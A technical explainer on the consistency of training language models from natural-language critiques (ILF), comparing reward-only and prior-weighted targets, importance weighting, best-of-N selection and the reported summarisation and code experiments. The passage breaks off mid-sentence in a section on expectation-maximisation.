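# Consistency of learning language models from natural-language critiques of their outputs

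## What it means to recover the intended distribution from critiques

A language model assigns a probability to every text that could follow a given prompt, and developers can use written comments on its outputs to change those probabilities. A critic, who may be a person, a program or another model, reads an output and writes a critique, which may cover what is wrong with it, what is right, or what to change. A refiner, often the same model or a closely related one, uses the critique to rewrite the output. Developers then train the original model on the rewritten text, called the refinement, so that it learns to produce such text from the prompt alone.

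Several papers describe this procedure as Bayesian inference, or as closing the distance between the model and an ideal distribution over outputs. This mathematical claim, which can be false, implies that a developer with unlimited critiques and computing power would end up with one particular distribution, and that this is the distribution the developer wanted.

### One summary, from first output to refinement

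In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) had InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a woman wonders whether to ask her boyfriend if he lied about visiting an ex. The prompt $x$ is the post together with the instruction to summarise it. InstructGPT's first output, $y_0$, summarised the post as a single question and described the boyfriend as "committed".

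Two of the researchers wrote the critiques. In the critique $f$ of this summary, the writer called it good but short of detail. The writer asked for it to drop "committed", which the post does not stress, and to say that the suspected visit came after only four months together, that the boyfriend denied it when both of them were drunk, and that he has lied before. InstructGPT then received the post, the summary and the critique, and produced 20 candidate refinements. The team kept the candidate whose embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning) was closest to that of the critique. This refinement, $y_1$, drops "committed", places the visit early in the relationship, and mentions the drunken denial and the earlier lies, but it leaves out the four months. When InstructGPT had to improve the summary without a critique, it kept "committed" and added only that the author was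 torn.

The researchers did this for 100 posts and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the 100 refinements they had kept, with only the post as input. Every step before fine-tuning involved chance. A different first summary would have drawn a different critique, another critic might have chosen a different fault, and the 20 candidates differed from one another. Formally, the critic is a distribution $p(f \mid x, y_0)$ and the refiner a distribution $p(y_1 \mid x, y_0, f)$.

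The 2022 report, a workshop paper, described the method but gave no theory of what it leads to. Two papers from March 2023, by largely the same group, supplied the theory and named the method imitation learning from language feedback (ILF). *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) extended the summarisation work to 5,000 critiques by paid annotators, and *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to short Python programs. A journal version, *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024), combined the two lines of work. The early results did not all hold up. In 2022 human evaluators preferred the trained model's summaries to those of Reddit users about 51% of the time; in 2023, with more varied critiques and stronger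 human summaries for comparison, training on 100 refinements did no better than training on 100 unrevised first summaries. These experiments used GPT-3 and CodeGen, models from 2022 or earlier, and are now dated. Models were already writing critiques in 2022, though in the 2023 code experiments such critiques led to far lower pass rates than human ones. In 2025 and 2026 research moved towards model-written critiques and self-distillation, which trains a model that does not see the critique to match the same model when it does. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of papers on self-correction and verbal feedback at several hundred, up from a handful in early 2020.

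### Reward, cross-entropy and the two KL divergences

For a fixed prompt $x$, let $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ and $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probabilities that the starting model and the trained model give to the complete output $y$. Each model's probabilities add up to 1 over all outputs, and its support is the set of outputs with nonzero probability.

A reward $R(x, y)$ measures how good the output $y$ is for the prompt $x$. For programs, Chen and colleagues set it to 1 if the program passes all its unit tests and to 0 otherwise, so a computer can calculate it. For summaries, the intended reward is human judgement of quality, for which no formula exists. Scheurer and colleagues therefore asked an instruction-tuned model whether a refinement incorporated the critique, and used the probability of the answer "Yes" as a proxy reward. They write both rewards as $R$, but the two functions can rank outputs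 differently.

To turn rewards into probabilities, the papers give each output a weight of $\exp(\beta R)$ and divide by the sum of the weights. The number $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. At $\beta = 0$ the reward has no influence; as $\beta$ grows, the weight gathers on the outputs with the highest reward. A difference of 1 in reward multiplies the weight by $e^{\beta}$. (The sources disagree on the symbol. Some divide the reward by $\beta$, which makes it a temperature, and the 2023 summarisation paper does one thing in its main text and the other in its appendix. Below, $\beta$ always multiplies the reward.)

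The distribution that training is meant to reach is the target distribution, $p^*$. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model $\pi$ predicts outputs that come from it:

$$H(p^*, \pi) = -\sum_y p^*(y \mid x)\,\log \pi(y \mid x).$$

Ordinary supervised training lowers this quantity on a set of example texts. Its link to "distance" runs through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The forward KL divergence averages over the target:

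$$\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y p^*(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} = H(p^*, \pi) - H(p^*, p^*).$$

The last term does not depend on $\pi$, so lowering the cross-entropy lowers the forward KL divergence by the same amount. The ILF papers rely on this identity when they present fine-tuning as a way to approach $p^*$. Their argument holds only if the training texts are sampled from $p^*$ or are weighted to correct for coming from another distribution.

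The reverse KL divergence averages over the trained model instead:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p^*) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{p^*(y \mid x)}.$$

Both divergences are zero only when $\pi = p^*$, but they penalize different errors. The forward divergence is infinite if the model gives zero probability to anything in the target's support, so minimizing it favors a model that covers every kind of output the target contains. The reverse divergence is infinite if the model puts probability on anything outside the target's support, but it can stay finite when the model produces only a few of the acceptable outputs.

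### Two targets under one name

The literature uses two different target distributions. ILF aims at a distribution that depends on the reward and nothing else, which may be called the reward-only target:

$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\beta R(x, y)\big).$$

The other has the starting model as a factor, and may be called the prior-weighted target:

$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(\beta R(x, y)\big).$$

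It comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to earn a high reward and penalise it for straying from where it began. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that this penalised objective is a reverse KL divergence in disguise. With $\beta$ as inverse temperature and $Z$ as the sum of the weights, their result reads

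$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(x, y)] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\big(\log Z - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p^*)\big).$$

Since $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, the best model is the prior-weighted target. This target has the form of Bayes' rule, with $\pi_0$ as the prior, $\exp(\beta R)$ as the evidence, and $p^*$ as the posterior. Without the penalty, the best model would produce only the highest-reward outputs.

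An example invented for this report shows how much the two targets can differ. Suppose a prompt has only three possible summaries. A and B are good and have reward 1, and C is bad and has reward 0. The starting model gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. With $\beta = \ln 4$, the reward term gives a good summary four times the weight of a bad one. The reward-only weights are then 4, 4 and 1, which sum to 9, and the prior-weighted weights are 2.4, 0.8 and 0.2, which sum to 3.4.

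| | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| Starting model | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Reward-only target | 4/9 ≈ 0.444 | 4/9 ≈ 0.444 | 1/9 ≈ 0.111 | 0.889 |
| Prior-weighted target | 0.706 | 0.235 | 0.059 | 0.941 |

The reward-only target gives A and B equal probability because they are equally good, while the prior-weighted target keeps the starting model's three-to-one ratio of A to B. The two targets differ at every setting of $\beta$. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the probability of C goes to zero under both, but the probabilities of A and B tend to 0.5 and 0.5 under the reward-only target and to 0.75 and 0.25 under the prior-weighted target. A model that matched the prior-weighted target perfectly would be only slightly closer to the reward-only target than the starting model is in forward KL divergence (0.148 against 0.156), and slightly further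 away in reverse KL (0.140 against 0.138).

The right target depends on what the three-to-one preference reflects. The developer will want to keep the preference if A reads better in some way that the reward misses, but remove it if it is an accident of the training data. Another reason to distrust the reward-only formula at moderate $\beta$ is that, for real text, it gives weight to every string of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), including gibberish. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{225}$ strings of 48 tokens, the length limit in the summarisation experiments. Suppose that a trillion of them are good summaries with reward 1 and the rest have reward 0. Then $\beta$ must be about 490 for good summaries to make up half of the reward-only target. The prior-weighted target avoids this problem because the starting model hardly ever writes gibberish.

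The papers do not distinguish between the two targets. The main text of Scheurer and colleagues' 2023 paper uses the reward-only target. Its appendix presents ILF as Bayesian inference and likens it to reinforcement learning from human feedback. There, the derivation starts from the prior-weighted target, which is the model's own distribution multiplied by the probability that an output is of high quality.

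### Consistency, and three ways to lose it

A training procedure is consistent if the trained model's distribution converges to the target as the number of critiques and samples grows. The term comes from statistics, where it describes an estimator that converges to the true value as data accumulate. A procedure can be consistent for one of the two targets but not the other, so a claim of consistency is ambiguous without a stated target.

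Good benchmark results are no evidence of consistency. In the journal version, Chen and colleagues reported that ILF raised the share of programs that passed their tests at the first attempt from 26% to 36%, which is a gain in average reward. But a model that always wrote summary A would have an average reward of 1, higher than that of either target, while its forward KL divergence from both would be infinite because it would never write B. Scheurer and colleagues estimated KL divergences between the fine-tuned summarisation model and GPT-3, and got 0.60 when averaging over GPT-3's outputs and 1.10 when averaging over the fine-tuned model's. These estimates measure how far the model moved from GPT-3, but not whether it moved towards $p^*$.

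Korbak and colleagues argue for recovering the full distribution because it lets developers measure a model's uncertainty, and because the single most probable output is often poor. The full distribution may not matter for some uses, and they concede that in tasks like summarisation there is a case for caring only about the single best output. Another benefit, promised in the ILF papers, is a diverse set of good outputs from which users can choose.

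Korbak and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure: choosing a target that does not capture what people want, and failing to approximate the chosen target. A finer division helps with critiques, because the developer is not given the reward and has to infer it from the comments.

With unlimited data and a model that can represent any distribution, training converges to whatever distribution minimises the loss, so it recovers $p^*$ only if $p^*$ is that minimiser. Suppose that a developer samples summaries from the starting model of the example, discards every C and trains on the rest with equal weight. The trained model will converge to 0.75, 0.25 and 0, which matches neither target at $\beta = \ln 4$. More data will only bring the model closer to this wrong distribution. Whether $p^*$ minimises the loss is also a question for ILF, because its training texts come from the refiner and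 not from $p^*$.

Even a perfect loss is no use if the critiques do not determine the target. The target is identifiable if an unlimited number of critiques would single out one intended behaviour. Suppose that the critic comments on A and C but never sees B. The comments fit the true rewards, but they fit equally well a world in which B is bad. In that world the reward-only target would assign 2/3 to A, 1/6 to B and 1/6 to C, whereas the true rewards give B 4/9. A better optimiser cannot fix this, because the critiques lack the information needed to tell the two cases apart. Choosing $\beta$ is a milder version of the same problem. A critic who writes that C misses the point of the post has said that C is worse than A, but not whether the model should write C one time in nine or one time in a thousand. Unless critics say how often a flawed output is acceptable, the developer has to choose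 $\beta$.

Once the loss and the critiques have fixed a target, reaching it still depends on the model class, the sample size and the optimiser. Korbak and colleagues point out that the target may lie outside the set of distributions that a given architecture can represent. A small sample may also miss some outputs entirely. In ten draws from the reward-only target, C fails to appear with probability $(8/9)^{10}$, or about 31%, and a model that fitted those ten draws exactly would give C probability zero and have an infinite forward KL divergence. With a hundred draws, the chance of missing C falls below one in 100,000. But real prompts have vastly more than three possible answers, so almost every good summary is missing from any training set, however large. The model has to generalise from the refinements in its training set to other outputs, and the KL identity does not guarantee that it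 will do so correctly.

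## Fine-tuning on refined outputs: what the derivation promises and what the loss fits

The training texts in ILF come from the refiner, while the theory is about texts from the target $p^*$. Scheurer and colleagues used a standard statistical correction for this difference in 2023, and Chen and colleagues repeated the derivation with small changes in the journal version. An appendix to the 2023 paper derives the same algorithm by expectation-maximisation. The correction is sound, but neither group could compute it for real text, and the algorithm they ran leaves it out.

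### From the target to a loss on refinements

The goal is to minimise the forward KL divergence from the reward-only target, averaged over prompts. As the previous section showed, this amounts to minimising the cross-entropy $H(p^*, \pi)$ on samples from $p^*$. But nobody can draw those samples, because the normalising constant of $p^*$ is a sum over every possible text and, for summaries, the reward has no formula.

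Importance sampling avoids the problem by drawing from an easier distribution $q$, the proposal, and weighting each sample by how much more often the target would have produced it:

$$H(p^*, \pi) = -\sum_{y_1} q(y_1 \mid x)\,\frac{p^*(y_1 \mid x)}{q(y_1 \mid x)}\,\log \pi(y_1 \mid x).$$

The two factors of $q$ cancel, so the equation holds for any $q$ that can produce every output in the target's support. If $q$ never produces one of those outputs, no choice of weights can recover it.

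In ILF the proposal is the whole procedure of drafting, critiquing and refining:

$$q(y_1 \mid x) = \sum_{y_0, f} \pi_0(y_0 \mid x)\; p(f \mid x, y_0)\; p(y_1 \mid x, y_0, f).$$

Many combinations of first output and critique could have led to the same refinement, and $q$ adds up the probabilities of all of them. With $N$ refinements, the developer would give the $i$-th one the importance weight $w_i = p^*(y_1^i \mid x)/q(y_1^i \mid x)$, then divide each weight by their sum. This division, called self-normalisation, removes the unknown constant in $p^*$.

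In the earlier example with three summaries, A and B have reward 1, C has reward 0 and $\beta = \ln 4$. If refinements follow $q = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$, the weights are 0.74 for A, 2.22 for B and 0.56 for C. Each copy of B counts three times as much as a copy of A, which offsets the fact that the refiner produces A three times as often. With unlimited refinements, the trained model converges to the reward-only target, $(4/9, 4/9, 1/9)$.

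So the full derivation implies consistency even with a poor critic and a poor refiner, as long as together they can produce everything in the target's support. $R$ alone defines the target. The critiques only bring $q$ closer to $p^*$, which makes the weights more even and reduces the number of samples a developer needs.

### Leaving the proposal out of the weights

Computing $q(y_1 \mid x)$ for a single refinement would require summing over every first output and every critique that a person might write about it. Both papers avoid this by assuming that $q$ is constant across the samples. A constant cancels in self-normalisation, so the weight becomes $\exp(\beta R)$. Both papers justify the assumption by the high quality of human critiques, which Scheurer and colleagues say implies that the samples are all equally good.

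This reason rests on confusing how good a refinement is, which depends on $R$, with $q$, which is how often the procedure produces it. Equally good texts can have very different probabilities. Suppose a refiner gives each token a probability of one half on average. A 30-token summary then has probability $2^{-30}$, and a 40-token summary has probability $2^{-40}$. The refiner produces the shorter summary about a thousand times as often, even if readers like both equally, and only a weight that contains $q$ would correct for this.

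The papers do not work out where training leads without that correction, but it takes only a few lines. Draw $N$ refinements from $q$, hold $\beta$ fixed and weight each by $\exp(\beta R)$. As $N$ grows, the weighted loss approaches

$$-\frac{\sum_{i} e^{\beta R(x, y_1^i)} \log \pi(y_1^i \mid x)}{\sum_{i} e^{\beta R(x, y_1^i)}} \;\longrightarrow\; -\sum_{y_1} \frac{q(y_1 \mid x)\, e^{\beta R(x, y_1)}}{Z_q(x)}\, \log \pi(y_1 \mid x),$$

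where $Z_q$ is the sum of $q\,e^{\beta R}$ over all outputs. The right-hand side is a cross-entropy, and a cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions are equal. The trained model therefore converges to

$$\pi_\infty(y_1 \mid x) \propto q(y_1 \mid x)\,\exp\big(\beta R(x, y_1)\big).$$

This has the form of the prior-weighted target, but its prior is the refinement distribution instead of the starting model. It is a Bayesian posterior, but neither target describes it.

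Convergence to this limit can be fast. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a sampler that draws $n$ outputs and keeps one at random, with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta R)$, where $\beta$ is $1/\lambda$ in the paper's notation. As $n$ grows, the distribution of the kept output approaches the normalised $q\,e^{\beta R}$, and the forward KL divergence between the two shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = \ln 4$, the paper's bound is about 0.11 nats at $n = 5$.

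In the running example, $q = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$ equals the starting model, as if the critiques had no effect on the refiner. The fitted distribution is then the prior-weighted target from the previous section. A better refiner might write the bad summary half as often and A more often, with $q = (0.75, 0.15, 0.10)$. The last column gives the forward KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, \cdot)$ from the reward-only target.

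| | A | B | C | Average reward | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-only target | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.111 | 0.889 | 0 |
| First refiner, $q$ | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.156 |
| Model fitted to its refinements | 0.706 | 0.235 | 0.059 | 0.941 | 0.148 |
| Better refiner, $q$ | 0.750 | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.262 |
| Model fitted to its refinements | 0.811 | 0.162 | 0.027 | 0.973 | 0.338 |

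With the better refiner, the trained model's average reward rises from 0.941 to 0.973, but its distance from the target more than doubles, to 0.338 nats. Some of that distance is harmless, because it comes from the model writing C less often than the target does. But about three quarters of it comes from the ratio of A to B, which is one to one in the target and five to one in the trained model. With the true importance weights, both refiners would have led to the target exactly.

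Dropping $q$ is harmless if the refiner produces all outputs equally often. No useful refiner strictly meets this condition, because it would have to produce gibberish as often as good outputs. A looser condition would be that $q$ is uniform across the good outputs and close to zero elsewhere. Dropping $q$ is also harmless if the developer wants $q$ as the prior, perhaps because the critics and refiner together reflect preferences that $R$ does not capture. But then the target is $q\,e^{\beta R}$, and the original claim about $p^*$ no longer applies.

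Weighting the refinements by $\exp(\beta R)$ also conflicts with the aim of making $q$ as close to $p^*$ as possible, which is meant to keep the variance of the importance weights low. If $q$ equalled $p^*$, every importance weight would be 1, and the right procedure would be to train on all the refinements equally. Weighting them by $\exp(\beta R)$ would count the reward a second time. In the example, a perfect refiner with $q = (4/9, 4/9, 1/9)$ would produce a trained model at $(0.485, 0.485, 0.030)$, which is the target for twice the intended $\beta$.

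### Asking whether the refinement follows the critique

The weight $\exp(\beta R)$ still contains the unknown reward. For summaries, the authors replaced $R(x, y_1)$ with the score described earlier, the probability that an instruction-tuned model answers "Yes" when asked whether the refinement incorporates the critique. They averaged this probability over five wordings of the question because the answers depended on the wording.

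This replacement makes two changes at once. One is that the judge sees the first output and the critique as well as the refinement. Scheurer and colleagues argue that the quality of a refinement does not depend on either, but that a judge can assess it more easily with both in view. That is reasonable. In formal terms, once the post and the refinement are known, the first summary and the critique must add nothing about whether the refinement is good. (Chen and colleagues word the assumption differently, as independence of quality, refinement and post given the first summary and the critique. Read literally, this would make a refinement's quality independent of its text, so it is presumably a slip.)

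The question itself also changed, and the independence assumption does not cover that change. A refinement can follow the critique and still be bad, because the critic wrote about $y_0$ and could not warn against mistakes introduced later. If a refinement of the boyfriend summary added every missing detail but also invented a break-up, the correct answer to the judge's question would still be "Yes". The instructions made this problem worse by asking annotators for only the most important shortcoming, although in 92% of the training samples the annotators reported that there was no other important one.

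At fixed $\beta$, replacing the true reward with the judge's score is harmless if the two differ by the same amount for all refinements of one output under one critique, since self-normalisation within that group cancels the difference. If the developer keeps only the top-scoring refinement, it is enough that the same refinement has the highest judge's score and the highest true reward.

Evidence from 2023 suggests that, on average, refinements that address the critique are also better summaries. When the judge chose one of five refinements, its choice dealt with the critique's most important point 57.4% of the time, compared with 49.6% for a random choice. Human evaluators preferred the judge's choice to the first summary 69.1% of the time, compared with 63.9% for a random choice. But the judge was a weak guide to quality, since its choice beat a random one only 56% of the time.

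### Keeping only the best refinement

The last step in the derivation sends $\beta$ to infinity. All the weight then falls on the highest-scoring of the $N$ refinements, and the loss becomes ordinary fine-tuning on one text per prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\log \pi(y_1^{\text{best}} \mid x)\big].$$

This is best-of-$N$ sampling followed by imitation. $\beta$ no longer appears in the algorithm, and the number of refinements, $N$, controls how strong the selection is. In the summarisation experiments, $N$ was 5.

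What this loss fits has a simple form. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a random draw from $q$ scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two outputs tie, best-of-$N$ returns $y$ with probability $F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$, a formula that *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) quotes from earlier work. When every single output is rare, as with long texts, this is close to

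$$q(y)\,N F(y)^{N-1} = N\,q(y)\,\exp\big((N-1)\log F(y)\big).$$

So best-of-$N$ also reweights $q$ exponentially, but with $\log F$ in place of the reward and $N - 1$ in place of $\beta$. It agrees with $q\,e^{\beta R}$ only if $\beta R$ equals $(N-1)\log F$ plus a constant. Because $F$ is an output's rank among the refiner's own outputs, best-of-$N$ depends on which outputs have higher rewards but not on the size of the gaps between them.

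If the judge gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0.99, then with $\beta = \ln 4$ and $q = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$, B's share of the fitted distribution would fall from 0.235 to 0.233. Under best-of-5, B is selected only if none of the five draws is A and at least one is B, which has probability $0.4^5 - 0.2^5$, or about 1%. Exact ties are rare when the scores are probabilities from a language model, but if A and B had tied and the developer had broken ties at random, B would have kept 25%.

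Yet sampling five refinements is also far from $\beta = \infty$. When ties are rare, the KL divergence of the best-of-$N$ distribution from $q$ is $\log N - (N-1)/N$ nats. Scheurer and colleagues use this formula for best-of-64, which gives 3.17 nats, and for best-of-5 it gives 0.81. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives an upper bound on the same divergence of about $\log N$ for rare outputs, and notes that this is too high by $(N-1)/N$, which agrees with the formula. If only one refinement in a hundred is good, five draws contain a good one about 5% of the time, and the other 95% of the training texts are each the best of five bad refinements. In the 2023 evaluation, 43% of the refinements that the judge selected did not address the critique's main point.

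The algorithm also draws all $N$ refinements from one first output and one critique, whereas the derivation treats them as independent draws from $q$. Every critique therefore contributes one training text, however poor its refinements are. Suppose that half of the critiques lead to refinements distributed as $(0.8, 0.2, 0)$ and the other half to $(0.4, 0.2, 0.4)$, which again average to $q = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$. With five independent draws from $q$, selection keeps C only if all five are C, which has probability 0.03%. With five draws from a single critique, it keeps C about 0.5% of the time, sixteen times as often, and every case comes from the worse critiques.

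Keeping only the best refinement is harmless if the developer's target is the set of highest-reward outputs, $N$ is large enough to find them, and $q$ does not favour some of them over others. In the running example, $q$ does favour one of them. As $\beta$ grows, the reward-only target tends to $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$, whereas best-of-$N$ with exact ties tends to $(0.75, 0.25, 0)$ as $N$ grows. The gap in forward KL is 0.144 nats, or 0.294 nats for the better refiner, and more refinements do not narrow either gap.

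### Whether the good outputs are diverse

Both papers claim that ILF has an advantage over reinforcement learning because it yields a distribution of high-quality outputs from which users can draw a varied selection, whereas reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest reward. This contrast is weaker than it looks, because reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also has a full distribution as its optimum, as Korbak and colleagues had shown in 2022.

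The claim would hold for the reward-only target, which treats equally good outputs equally, but it does not hold for the fitted distribution. With $q$ dropped from the weights, equally good outputs appear in the refiner's proportions. One way to measure the loss of diversity is the exponential of the entropy, which gives an effective number of outputs. Among the good summaries, this number is 2 for the target, 1.75 for the first refiner and 1.57 for the better one. Best-of-$N$ with a judge that never ties reduces diversity further, and for a fixed first output and critique it concentrates on a single refinement as $N$ grows.

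Some variety survives because selection happens separately for each critique. A critic who notes that the four months are missing and a critic who objects to "committed" will send the refiner in different directions, and the fitted distribution averages over both. This variety comes from the critics and the first outputs. A developer who collects one critique per prompt gets only one sample of it each time, so the model has to learn the rest by generalising across prompts.

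Chen and colleagues' experiments provide one indirect check through pass@10, an estimate of the chance that at least one of ten sampled programs passes all the tests. It rose from 59% for the starting model to 68% after ILF, so the trained model was not producing the same program every time for a given task. But pass@10 requires only one correct program, so it doesn't measure whether the samples include different correct programs.

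### Programs that have to pass their tests

For code, Chen and colleagues use the unit tests twice. They discard first outputs that already pass, since these need no repair, and they discard refinements that fail. Writing $[\,\cdot\,]$ for a factor that is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, the proposal becomes

$$q_{\text{filtered}}(y_1 \mid x) \propto \sum_{y_0, f} \pi_0(y_0 \mid x)\,[R(x, y_0) = 0]\; p(f \mid x, y_0)\; p(y_1 \mid x, y_0, f)\,[R(x, y_1) = 1].$$

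Filtering refinements with tests avoids two of the problems with summaries. First, no judge has to decide whether a refinement follows the critique, although a wrong program can still pass the three tests for its task. Second, the reward is either 0 or 1, so all passing programs share the top reward, and keeping every one of them is exactly what $\beta = \infty$ requires. The authors drew one passing refinement at random for each task, which avoided ranking correct programs arbitrarily.

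The missing $q$ remains a problem, and the filter on first outputs makes it worse. Let A and B be correct programs and C a faulty one, with the starting model at $(0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$ as before. Only C reaches the critic. If the refiner turns C into A 30% of the time and into B 50% of the time, and otherwise fails, the surviving refinements follow $(0.375, 0.625, 0)$. The starting model gave A three times the probability of B, but a model that fitted this data would give B the higher probability. The loss fits the distribution of successful repairs, and the correct programs that the starting model already wrote do not affect it.

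Chen and colleagues state that the filtered proposal puts more probability on better programs than the starting model does. This is true whenever at least one refinement passes, because failing programs get no probability. However, this concerns only average reward, and the relative probabilities of the passing programs could be anything.

The experiment's filter was stricter than the formula's. It kept only tasks on which all 30 programs sampled from the model failed, so tasks that the model could sometimes solve contributed no training data. For each remaining task, an annotator chose a failing program that looked easy to fix. The critiqued programs were therefore not a random sample of the model's failures.

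### What the experiments measured

The experiments of 2023 and 2024 are dated, but they still show which quantities the authors checked.

For summarisation, annotators wrote 5,000 critiques of summaries by an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. The same model wrote the refinements, but the model fine-tuned on them was plain GPT-3, because OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning for the instruction-tuned version. The initial summaries therefore came from a different model than the one being trained. True importance weights would have corrected for this, but without them GPT-3 was fitted directly to the instruction-tuned model's tendencies. Human evaluators then compared summaries of 698 test posts with reference summaries written by annotators.

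| Method | Preferred to the human summary |
|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model, no further training | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 trained on the first summaries | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 trained on human summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 trained on refinements (ILF) | 31.3% |

The standard errors are about 1.7 points, so the lead of refinements over human summaries is small compared with the noise. In a separate evaluation with different competing summaries, the two scored 36.0% and 35.4%. The headline result, 50.8%, also comes from that second evaluation. For each post, the authors drew 64 summaries from the ILF model and kept the one scored highest by a reward model trained on human comparisons. Best-of-64 on the instruction-tuned model, without ILF, reached 45.1%. Most of the gain over ILF alone thus came from selection at test time, which does not change what the trained model has learned.

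Scheurer and colleagues were surprised that refinements made better training data than human summaries, since human evaluators rated the human summaries higher. They also found that a model trained on refinements predicted new refinements better than a model trained on human summaries predicted new human summaries. They take this as a sign that the distribution of refinements is easier to approximate, which could help explain the surprising result. But cross-entropy is also lower when texts are less varied, so the comparison does not show which model came closer to its own training distribution. Either way, the model trained on refinements approximates the distribution of selected refinements, not $p^*$.

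The code experiment used CodeGen-Mono, a model with 6.1 billion parameters, and Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP), a benchmark of 974 beginner-level tasks. The refiner was a second copy of CodeGen-Mono, trained on 44 tasks with human critiques and repairs. It produced at least one passing repair for 61% of 128 further tasks, which left 78 programs for the final training run. Pass@1, the chance that a single sampled program passes all tests, was measured on 100 other tasks.

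| Training data | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26% | 59% |
| MBPP's own solutions | 22% | 63% |
| Human-written repairs | 33% | 68% |
| Refinements (ILF) | 36% | 68% |

Training on refinements raised the score from the starting model's 26% to 36%, a gain of ten points. The abstract instead reports a rise from 22%, the score after training on the benchmark's own solutions, which made the model worse. The authors suspect that these solutions look unfamiliar to CodeGen-Mono, because more of them than of the refinements have a very low probability under the model. If that is right, the refinements worked well partly because they stayed close to $\pi_0$, which the prior-weighted target takes into account, unlike the reward-only target.

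In another comparison, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the refinements from the same kind of human critiques. The trained model reached 34% and 32% respectively, although GPT-4 was a far better programmer than CodeGen-Mono. All the training programs had passed their tests, so they had the same reward. Differences of two to four points on 100 tasks may be noise, but there is no sign that a stronger refiner leads to a better model.

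All of these figures measure the quality of outputs, which can rise while the distance to $p^*$ grows, as the table of refiners showed. Scheurer and colleagues also estimated how far fine-tuning moved GPT-3, by sampling 2,000 texts of 64 tokens without giving the models any post to summarise. Averaged over the fine-tuned model's texts, the divergence from GPT-3 was 1.10 nats after training on refinements, 0.83 after training on first summaries and 0.55 after training on human summaries. The order surprised them, because they had expected refinements to change the model less than human summaries would. These estimates do not measure the distance to $p^*$ either, and because the models were given no posts, they do not measure changes in $\pi(y \mid x)$, the distribution that the derivation is about.

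## The Bayesian account: conditioning a model on the feedback it would receive

In the importance-sampling derivation, the reward defines the target, and critiques only help the developer find good texts. The Bayesian account treats approval as evidence. The developer starts with the probabilities that the model already assigns to texts and updates them on learning that a text was approved. The result depends on whose approval it is and on whether training actually computes this conditional distribution.

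### Penalised reward as a posterior

The identity that Korbak and colleagues proved in 2022 takes two lines to derive. Write the reward as $\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log e^{\beta R}$ and put the penalty into the same sum:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(x,y)] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta R(x,y)}}{\pi(y\mid x)}.$$

The numerator is $Z\,p^*(y \mid x)$, where $p^*$ is the prior-weighted target. Taking $\log Z$ out of the sum leaves $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p^*)$, which gives the identity stated in the first section.

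For $p^*$ to be a posterior, there must be an event to condition on. Korbak and colleagues introduce one, roughly "this output is optimal", with probability $\exp(\beta R)$. A probability cannot exceed 1, so no reward may exceed zero. If the reward has a maximum, subtracting it from every reward meets this requirement and leaves $p^*$ unchanged. In the running example of three summaries, the event then has probability 1 for A and B and 1/4 for C. Multiplying these probabilities by the starting model's and dividing by the sum gives the prior-weighted target again.

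The developer assumes this event rather than observing it, and $\beta$ sets how much the assumption counts. Doubling $\beta$ squares the event's probability, which has the same effect as observing the event twice, independently. Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on choosing such settings, and that it does not explain why the average reward in earlier experiments rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model.

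The equivalence defines a target but not how to reach it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) samples from the same posterior without training the language model, which suits models that developers can use only through an interface. The method runs several attempts at a task in parallel, periodically dropping the unpromising ones and copying the promising ones. With an exact estimate of future reward, the weighted attempts converge to the posterior as their number grows. In practice, Hwang and colleagues train a network to predict future reward from single attempts, and accept some bias from this simplification.

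### Refinement as expectation-maximisation

The appendix by Scheurer and colleagues carries this reasoning over to critiques. It also starts from an event, $I = 1$, which means that an output is of high quality by human standards. The aim is to raise the probability that the model's output has this property:

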